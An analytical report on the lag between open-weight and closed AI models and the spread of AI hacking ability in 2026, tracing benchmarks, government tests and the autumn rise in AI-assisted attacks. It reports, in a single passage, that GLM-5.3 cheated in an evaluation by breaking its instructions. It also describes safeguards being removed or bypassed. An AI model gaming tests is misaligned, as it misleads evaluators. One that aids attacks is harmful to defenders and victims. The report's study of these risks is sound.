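*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger discrepancy between benchmarks and the data OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the time horizon predicted from the models' ECI scores was 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times the one Google observed. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's real-work horizon was only about 12 minutes.

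The exact multiples deserve little weight, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores instead of measuring them, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But METR would still expect a difference between benchmarks and real work, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real jobs rely on background knowledge and conversations with colleagues. METR found that models performed substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with automatic checks.

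A model can also be unreliable on a single kind of task. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Consistent failures are easier to plan around than mixed results, because users soon learn which tasks not to give the model.

Because GPT-5's results on some tasks are mixed, it can do more tasks once than it does every time. If it succeeded on half of its attempts at the mixed tasks, it would pass about 50% of single attempts overall but succeed every time on only a third of all tasks.

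The same gap can arise on easy work. Suppose two models each answer 95% of simple questions correctly on a single try, and a tester then asks every question five times. The first model always fails the same 5% of questions, so it gets the other 95% right on all five tries. The second has a 5% chance of getting any question wrong on each try, so it gets only about 77% of them right on all five. A benchmark with one try per question would give both models the same score.

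## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most of the record holders so far have been *closed models*, which people can use only through the developer's service. The developer can refuse a request, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an *open-weight model*, which are the numbers it learned in training. The lag between the two groups is a poor guide to what most people use, but it shows how long an ability stays under its developers' control.

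CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, for instance by altering it so that it stops refusing requests. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government.) The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The first open-weight release with a given capability therefore marks when a criminal group could first have that capability without anyone's permission, however few people download the model.

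### Calculating the lag

An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on some index. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, with a score of 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first closed model to score at least that high was GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out on 7 August 2025. Kimi K2.5 was therefore 173 days behind, or nearly six months.

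Because the scores are uncertain, the measured lag depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Kimi K2.5's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 145 to 155, and it might be as good as closed models that came out after GPT-5. Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. By this generous rule, the best open models trailed by four months on average between January and May 2026. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the average is six months. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure, since the record rises 14 points a year and takes almost seven months to gain 8.

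The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is shortest on the day a new open leader is released. If one appears every two months, the average lag over all days is about a month longer than the average on release days.

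### Comparing the estimates

The table includes Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time.

| Source | Models | Tests | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3.5 |
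| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 (6 by the strict rule) |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's own selection | 6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Progress Index | 2.1 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Progress Index | 5.8 |

The one-month difference between Epoch AI's two headline figures is weak evidence that open models fell further behind closed ones. Epoch AI rounded the first figure to three months, the 90% interval for that estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI changed its method before making the second.

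Differences in how analysts treat ties explain some of the disagreement about individual models. Epoch AI treated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as tied with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, because its score of 128 was statistically indistinguishable from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. Raschka made no allowance for noise and put the same model 71 days behind.

The lag also depends on which countries' models a user can choose from. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, and Amazon Ergo was the best American open-weight model when it came out. A US agency limited to American models would have faced a lag almost three times as long as the first figure for Kimi.

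It is harder to say whether open models are catching up. On the Intelligence Index, their lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had shrunk to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated a straight line from that index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but did not expect the forecast to hold. On that date, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days. Across 18 separate benchmarks, however, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months.

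Long-term trends are doubtful because a test that separates today's models may be far too hard for old ones. The version of the Intelligence Index in use in June ranked Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, above open models that were stronger at the time, so *How far behind is open-source AI?* left Solar Mini out. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* deals with this by dividing the history into eras and using the benchmarks that mattered in each.

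### Public tests and private ones

How far GLM-5.2 appears to trail closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. Z.ai, the Chinese company that released it on 16 June 2026, placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would make it at most two months behind. On the Intelligence Index, it scored level with GPT-5.4, released in March. CAISI rated its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

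CAISI's results for individual tests show where the difference comes from. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

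GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the software test with public problems and by 36 points on PortBench, whose problems are not public. Developers can train a model on public questions or similar ones, and the questions may also end up in the training data by accident. Either would raise a model's score by more than its ability. But PortBench is only one test, and the gap may be wider there because it is harder. The mathematics test cannot show a gap because all three models get nearly everything right.

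A wider comparison in 2026 covered 17 benchmarks. For each one, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. The lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

Careless hosting could account for part of that difference. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use other companies that host the same weights instead of the Chinese developers' own services, and faults in that hosting sometimes lower the scores. Such faults cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two public tests.

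Test designers have responded by keeping more of their questions private. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its Intelligence Index to stop developers from gaming it. In October, it replaced several tests and raised the share with private questions or answers to 60%. Artificial Analysis reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out, trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version and by 12 on the new one.

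Tuning to public tests cannot be the whole reason, because the new version also contained harder tasks, which leave the leaders more room to pull ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results were also very uneven. It had the best score of any model on a test of command-line work, at 67%, but on a set of scientific research tasks done in the same kind of environment it scored 34%, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI says its estimates probably understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on its benchmark of assembling IKEA furniture, which tests visual and spatial reasoning. The lag on hacking tests was similar. Four months is a fair estimate for the kinds of task that developers train models to do, but six to ten months is safer for unfamiliar work.

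The lag may be longer still in real work, since developers train heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The large closed laboratories also have more paying customers, whose complaints and corrections show where a model fails. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these laboratories could train models directly on this feedback, and describes such training as the first clear technical area they could dominate. No one has measured the lag on real jobs, so the argument is plausible but untested.

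### Matching an old model and matching today's best

All of these lags are measured from past results, so a lag of three months does not mean that open models will reach today's record in three months.

On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. Closed models had passed Amazon Ergo's score of 323 in early June and Kimi's 337 at the start of September, so they gained about 14 points in 84 days. At that pace, gaining 31 points would take six months. But closed models gained the next 31 points in the three months to December, so the estimated lag is either three or six months, depending on the period used.

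The backward-looking lag is the right measure when a certain score is enough to do harm, because the danger then depends on when an open model first reaches that score, even if closed models have since improved. The gap to today's best model matters more to a company choosing a model, or to a defender who hopes to use a stronger model than the attacker's.

Open-weight progress also comes in large steps. On 27 October 2026, the best open-weight model scored 32 on the new Intelligence Index, below the 36 scored by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model. Eight days later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had already scored 46. That release raised the best open-weight score by 14 points, more than the 12 points that still separated Kimi from October's leader.

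### What fits on a home computer

Only people with the right hardware can run an open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Even stored at four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 44 of the largest consumer graphics cards, at 32 gigabytes each. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. A business or a criminal group can rent such chips, but a hobbyist with a gaming computer needs a much smaller model.

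In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year or less. Its later ECI data allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 gigabytes at four bits each and so fit on one good card. It came out on 25 February 2026 and scored 144.9, slightly below the 147.3 that OpenAI's o3 had reached just over ten months earlier, on 16 April 2025.

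The finding still held in early 2026, but only narrowly. This check uses one model with an uncertain score, and Epoch AI's data are for the version Alibaba hosts, which may be better than a copy compressed to fit a home computer. If small models fall further behind on private tests by as much as large open models do, they already trail by more than a year on unfamiliar work. For late 2026, a year is a reasonable guess for the lag on familiar tasks but probably too short for unfamiliar ones.

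Qwen 3.5 Flash trailed closed models by ten months, and the gap in scores was also wide. On the day of its release, the best closed model scored 156.6, almost 12 points higher than Qwen.

### Why access spreads while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of why capabilities spread without the leaders losing their advantage. Let i be the money a developer spends on computing power to train a model, and p the model's performance. Then

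p = f(i)

where f stands for how efficiently money turns into performance. It improves for two reasons. Chips do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same result.

As f improves, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the *performance effect*. The performance effect helps the biggest spenders too, so they keep reaching new levels first.

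The cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. Separate estimates of the two causes combine to give a similar rate of 3.6-fold a year. Calculations per dollar doubled roughly every two years, and better algorithms halved the number of calculations needed every nine months.

Pilz and colleagues describe three kinds of developer. As an invented example, suppose a large company spends $1 billion on training, a smaller firm $10 million and an individual $10,000. Suppose also that the cost of any given performance falls tenfold every two years, and that each tenfold increase in spending or tenfold fall in cost adds 10 points to a model's score. A dangerous capability, X, appears at 100 points.

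| Year | Cost of reaching X | Large company's score | Smaller firm's score | Individual's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | $1 billion | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 6 | $10 million | 120 | 100 | 70 |
| 12 | $10,000 | 150 | 130 | 100 |

The falling cost of X is the access effect, and the rising scores are the performance effect. The smaller firm gets X four years after the large company, and the individual gets it ten years after, but the large company's lead over each never shrinks. When the individual reaches 100, the large company is at 150. The newsletter Interconnects describes the same pattern among real models, with the best closed models opening up new and more valuable tasks while open ones remain in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

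In general, if both developers' budgets stay constant,

lag = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

where a threefold fall in cost counts as 3. For the large company and the smaller firm, that is ln(100) ÷ ln(3.16), or four years. The lag stays constant as long as the budgets and the pace of improvement do, which fits Dborin's flat average of five months.

The model is much worse at predicting the length of the real lag. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. Cheaper chips can't make up for that difference because it is measured in computation, not money, so better algorithms would have to. At the pace of algorithmic improvement measured for image recognition, this would take 2.6 years, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months.

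Part of the discrepancy may come from the data. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, algorithms for language may improve faster than those for images, and public benchmarks may overstate Kimi's capability. But algorithms would have to improve more than a hundredfold a year to explain the whole difference. More likely, followers also have ways to catch up that take less compute than the model assumes.

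### Copying, released weights and ceilings

A developer can improve a model more cheaply through *distillation*, which means training it on a stronger model's answers instead of repeating the stronger model's training. In January 2025, DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, trained it further on the outputs of its own R1 model, and published it alongside R1.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, violates the assumption that all developers benefit equally from progress. It lets a follower reach a given capability with less effort than the leader needed, but only once the follower can query the leader's model. Distillation can therefore shorten the lag a great deal, but it is unlikely on its own to put a follower ahead, and others can't use it if a laboratory keeps its best model to itself. A distilled model may also learn most about the kinds of question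 its developer thought to ask, which would be another reason for open models to do worse on private tests.

Other changes in the model favour the leaders. Pilz and colleagues note that the biggest spenders had been doubling their investment every two years and increasingly kept their best algorithms secret. In the example above, a large company that doubled its budget every two years would gain an extra 3 points with each doubling. By year 12, its lead over the smaller firm would have grown from 20 points to 38. Real open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier, so bigger budgets of their own, shared research or distillation must have offset most of this advantage.

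Once a developer releases a model's weights, people are no longer limited to models they can train themselves. If the smaller firm in the example publishes its model in year 6, the individual gets X that year instead of in year 12 and pays only to run it. If the large company publishes its model in year 2, everyone gets X then. The date depends on when a developer that has reached X first publishes its weights or has them stolen, not on the individual's training budget.

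Followers can catch up completely if performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending now barely improves them. If no score above 110 were useful in the example, the large company would reach the ceiling in year 4, the smaller firm in year 8 and the individual in year 14, after which all three would be equal.

Ceilings of this kind are more likely in narrow jobs, such as sorting routine documents, where a model only needs to be good enough. Interconnects expects open models to win a growing share of this repetitive work. A score near 100% on one test, like GLM-5.2's in school mathematics, is not such a ceiling.

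## AI hacking ability in 2026

In 2026, hacking ability spread from the best closed models to open-weight ones, and attacks by people using AI rose sharply that autumn. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for this ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that some of the largest jumps AISI has seen came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

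### The April jump and who had access

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build a sophisticated attack on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other companies' models to gain the same ability, so it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in critical software.

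OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards that refuse some requests. CAISI tested both models with these outer safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability. The figures are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into working attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

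Mythos Preview clearly led the first test, while GPT-5.5's lead on the second is small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June, two months after the jump, but it scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5 on either test.

### AISI's July study

In July, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The estimate used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one kind of skill, at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, and 19 someone with three to ten. The other eight need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

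At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months.

A model's result can depend heavily on how much text it may produce. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3-Codex could do half of the tasks that take human experts about three hours. When researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to ten and a half hours. AISI's main comparison allowed only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. But when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones, so the limit affects how capable the models look more than how far open-weight models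 lag behind closed ones.

AISI's second test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The best closed models of the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly finished the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

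DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro must therefore lag the frontier on long attacks by more than seven months, above AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. A model may also stall because it cannot follow a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so a model that does well on them could still fail against a well-protected company.

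### What an attack costs

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on narrow tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

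For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 runs with V4-Pro. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success (a made-up figure), the chance that at least one of the 71 succeeds would be 97%. But extra runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. Low prices therefore matter most for easy attacks on many targets, where a weak model sometimes succeeds and the attacker loses almost nothing by failing.

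GLM-5.2's price was low, and its safeguards did little to limit its use for hacking. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an openly malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test.

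### How long open-weight models took to reach the April level

AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether future open-weight models would match the April jump. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had matched all came out in or before February. Open-weight models might take longer to match an unusually large jump, or might never match it, just as the average Cornish engine never reached the best duty of 1830.

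In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it said could automate advanced hacking tasks almost as well as the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). At first only trusted partners could use it, but Z.ai had released it without such limits by 29 September, when Fasano and colleagues published their tests. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the model came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks in those tests. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

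Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open-weight models are dangerous. But on 17 September, CAISI, which has no products to sell, had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Epoch AI published its estimate in October, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index made from hacking tests and found that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the August announcement dates those closed models to January or February, before the April jump. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the result compares the best open-weight model at the time they wrote with closed models from six to seven months before. Counting back from late October gives March or April, which is much closer to Anthropic's finding.

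GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate its hacking ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found the model could carry out multi-stage attacks, but that the model broke the instructions in a separate evaluation. Cheating raises a benchmark score without making the model a better hacker, although a model that ignores limits is no less dangerous when a criminal uses it.

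The next leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, resolved most of the doubt. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with the model that AISI takes to represent the best closed models of June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro from 4 November, so open-weight models had reached the April level by then at the latest, about seven months after the jump. If GLM-5.3 had already reached that level, they took four or five months.

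| Tests | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | best closed models | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | best closed models | 6 to 7 |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview (nearly) | 4 to 5 |
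| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 |

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to make it worse at hacking, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. The change doubled the share of tasks the model failed but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over the earlier model. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and planning, which a developer cannot remove without making the model worse at ordinary work.

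### The attacks that followed

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked" rise in AI-assisted attacks across sectors, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) dates the start of the rise to September.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the rise to attackers using software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack. Security professionals originally built this software to test their clients' defences. Attackers combined it with cheap open-weight models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. These systems worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, and they cost little to run on many targets at once.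 They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. News reports linked one of them to an October attack on the European Commission.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, the total for October would be about 1,600, more than eight times the spring level. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the total also includes attacks that did not use AI. The number of separate attacks may have grown less than the number of reports, because one breach at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

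On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The British, Japanese and American evidence therefore all points to unusually frequent attacks by October. Only the British report gives a start date for the rise, and the NCSC gave no count to show its size.

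### Did open-weight models cause the rise?

The order of events fits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and had released it widely by late September, and the attacks increased from September. The NCSC, which helps victims and sees incidents directly, also named open-weight models as one reason attacks became cheaper.

The timing is weak evidence on its own, though, because developers released powerful open-weight models so often. GLM-5.2 came out in June, Moonshot had announced the weights of Kimi K3 for the end of July, GLM-5.3 followed in August and September, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. A rise that began in almost any month of the second half of the year would have come within two months after a release. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't have caused the rise, because its weights came out afterward.

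Attackers also had access to closed models. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in a large espionage campaign. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Both cases came before the wide release of GLM-5.3. The NCSC mentioned open-weight models and illegal resellers together but did not estimate how many attacks relied on each. If most attackers bought resold access, the lag between open-weight and closed models had little effect on when the rise happened.

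According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. The attacks probably did not require a model as good as Mythos Preview. V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 had been available since the spring and early summer, and V4-Pro cost a small fraction of what a closed model did. If cheap models were enough, the attacks could have increased months before September. The delay may have come from the attackers, since someone had to adapt the software, and criminals had to hear about it and learn to use it.

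Open-weight models probably contributed to the rise, mainly by making familiar attacks cheap and easy to repeat. The evidence does not show that the rise began because one of them reached the April level. Counting attacks according to the model used would help settle this. If attacks with open-weight models began to rise only after GLM-5.3's release, and attacks with resold access stayed flat, the case for a causal link would be much stronger.

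### What defenders did with the interval

In the roughly five months between the April jump and the start of the rise, defenders found and repaired flaws at an unprecedented rate. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

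Open-weight models helped defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 alongside a service that uses it to look for flaws in code. It limited the model to partners at first, which gave them a head start of a few weeks. Anthropic had given its partners a longer one with Mythos Preview.

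A security fix protects people only once they install it, and attackers can learn from it in the meantime. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model used the fixes to work out how to attack people who did not have them, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Fixing flaws faster can therefore give attackers more openings unless the fixes also reach users faster.

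Computer owners install security fixes gradually, much as factories install new machines. Suppose each month owners install a fix on a fifth of the computers that still lack it. After five months, about a third of the computers are still exposed, even if the developer published the fix on the first day. The owners who are slowest to update are also the easiest targets for an attacker who can search the whole internet with little effort.

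Much of the work may also have addressed a different problem from the one that arrived first. Project Glasswing looked for unknown flaws in widely used software, but the autumn's attackers mostly exploited known weaknesses in particular organisations, such as a forgotten password or key, which the software's developer cannot fix. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, and most organisations could have started on that in April without access to Mythos Preview. Still, Glasswing may be part of the reason attackers kept to known weaknesses, since defenders had already repaired many of the previously unknown ones.

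AI may help attackers more than defenders for some time. David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, expected this in the short term because automated defences were not yet reliable enough. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described responders as strained by the many serious vulnerabilities that came to light in October, but took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now finding and repairing flaws.

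### What each series showed, month by month

The table lists 2026 events by the month when someone following the news could have learned of them. A dash means no major change that month.

| Month | Best closed models | Open-weight models | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jump ahead | DeepSeek V4-Pro matches a model from November 2025 | — |
| May | — | Epoch AI puts their general lag at four months | — |
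| June | Mythos 5 comes out | GLM-5.2 comes out | — |
| July | Two models nearly finish AISI's 32-step attack | AISI puts their hacking lag at 4 to 7 months | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| August | — | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 to partners | Reports of autonomous attacks on an Asian government |
| September | — | CAISI and Anthropic publish tests of GLM-5.3 | The rise begins, but no agency has announced it |
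| October | — | Epoch AI puts the hacking lag at 6 to 7 months | European Commission attack |
| November | — | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights come out | NCSC announces the rise |
| December | Two models solve AISI's hardest network | AISI finds Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Mythos 5 | FBI warning |

Someone who followed only the best closed models would have known in April, five months before the rise, that AI could build sophisticated attacks by itself, but not when criminals would have that ability. If open-weight models followed with the lag of six to ten months measured in 2025, criminals would have it between October 2026 and February 2027. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, made a similar but vaguer forecast that AI would transform hacking within months, not years.

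Someone tracking open-weight models would have learned in July that they had reached the frontier's February level, and by late September that one was close to its April level. This left little or no time to prepare, because attacks were already increasing, but it did show which abilities anyone could now download. That person would have needed to track price as well as the best score, because V4-Pro was never the leader but may have been good enough for the attacks that occurred.

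Incident counts were the last evidence to arrive. On 3 November, about two months into the rise in attacks, British officials cited the large number of newly discovered vulnerabilities as evidence of change, but said experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements may not contradict each other, because the first probably concerned new vulnerabilities and the second also covered old weaknesses. Even so, anyone waiting for an official count would have learned of the rise eight to twelve weeks after it began. The individual cases from July and August were public earlier, but nobody could have told from so few whether many more would follow.

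By December the best closed models had moved ahead again. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risks after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the network had no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. If open-weight models again take four to seven months to catch up, they will be able to solve the same network between April and July 2027.

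## AI models kept inside laboratories

That forecast starts from the date when outsiders learned that the two models had solved the network. The models' developers had them earlier, so the ability existed before any public series showed it. The *internal frontier* is the ability of the strongest models that laboratories have built, released or not. Outsiders usually learn its level only later, just as the TOP500 could not rank LineShine until its owner submitted a result.

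### From first use to public release

A record series usually dates an ability to a model's release. For example, Epoch AI's data include pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro but date both to 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released the models. Companies rarely say when their staff began to use a model, so the known intervals between internal use and release rest on several kinds of evidence.

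| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Interval | Evidence for the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about September 2022 | March 2023 | about 6 months | OpenAI's account of its safety work before release |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | at least 117 days | OpenAI's public announcement |
| GLM-5.3 | mid-August 2026 | by 29 September 2026 | about 6 weeks or less | Z.ai's announcement to partners |
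| Internal Model 1 (OpenAI) | May or June 2026 | none planned | no end date | OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident |

The figure for GPT-4 comes from *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a study of how European law treats models that companies use themselves. The study also says that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before release, but not how long before. The evidence for Astra also gives only the order of events. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the capabilities of this "upcoming" model.

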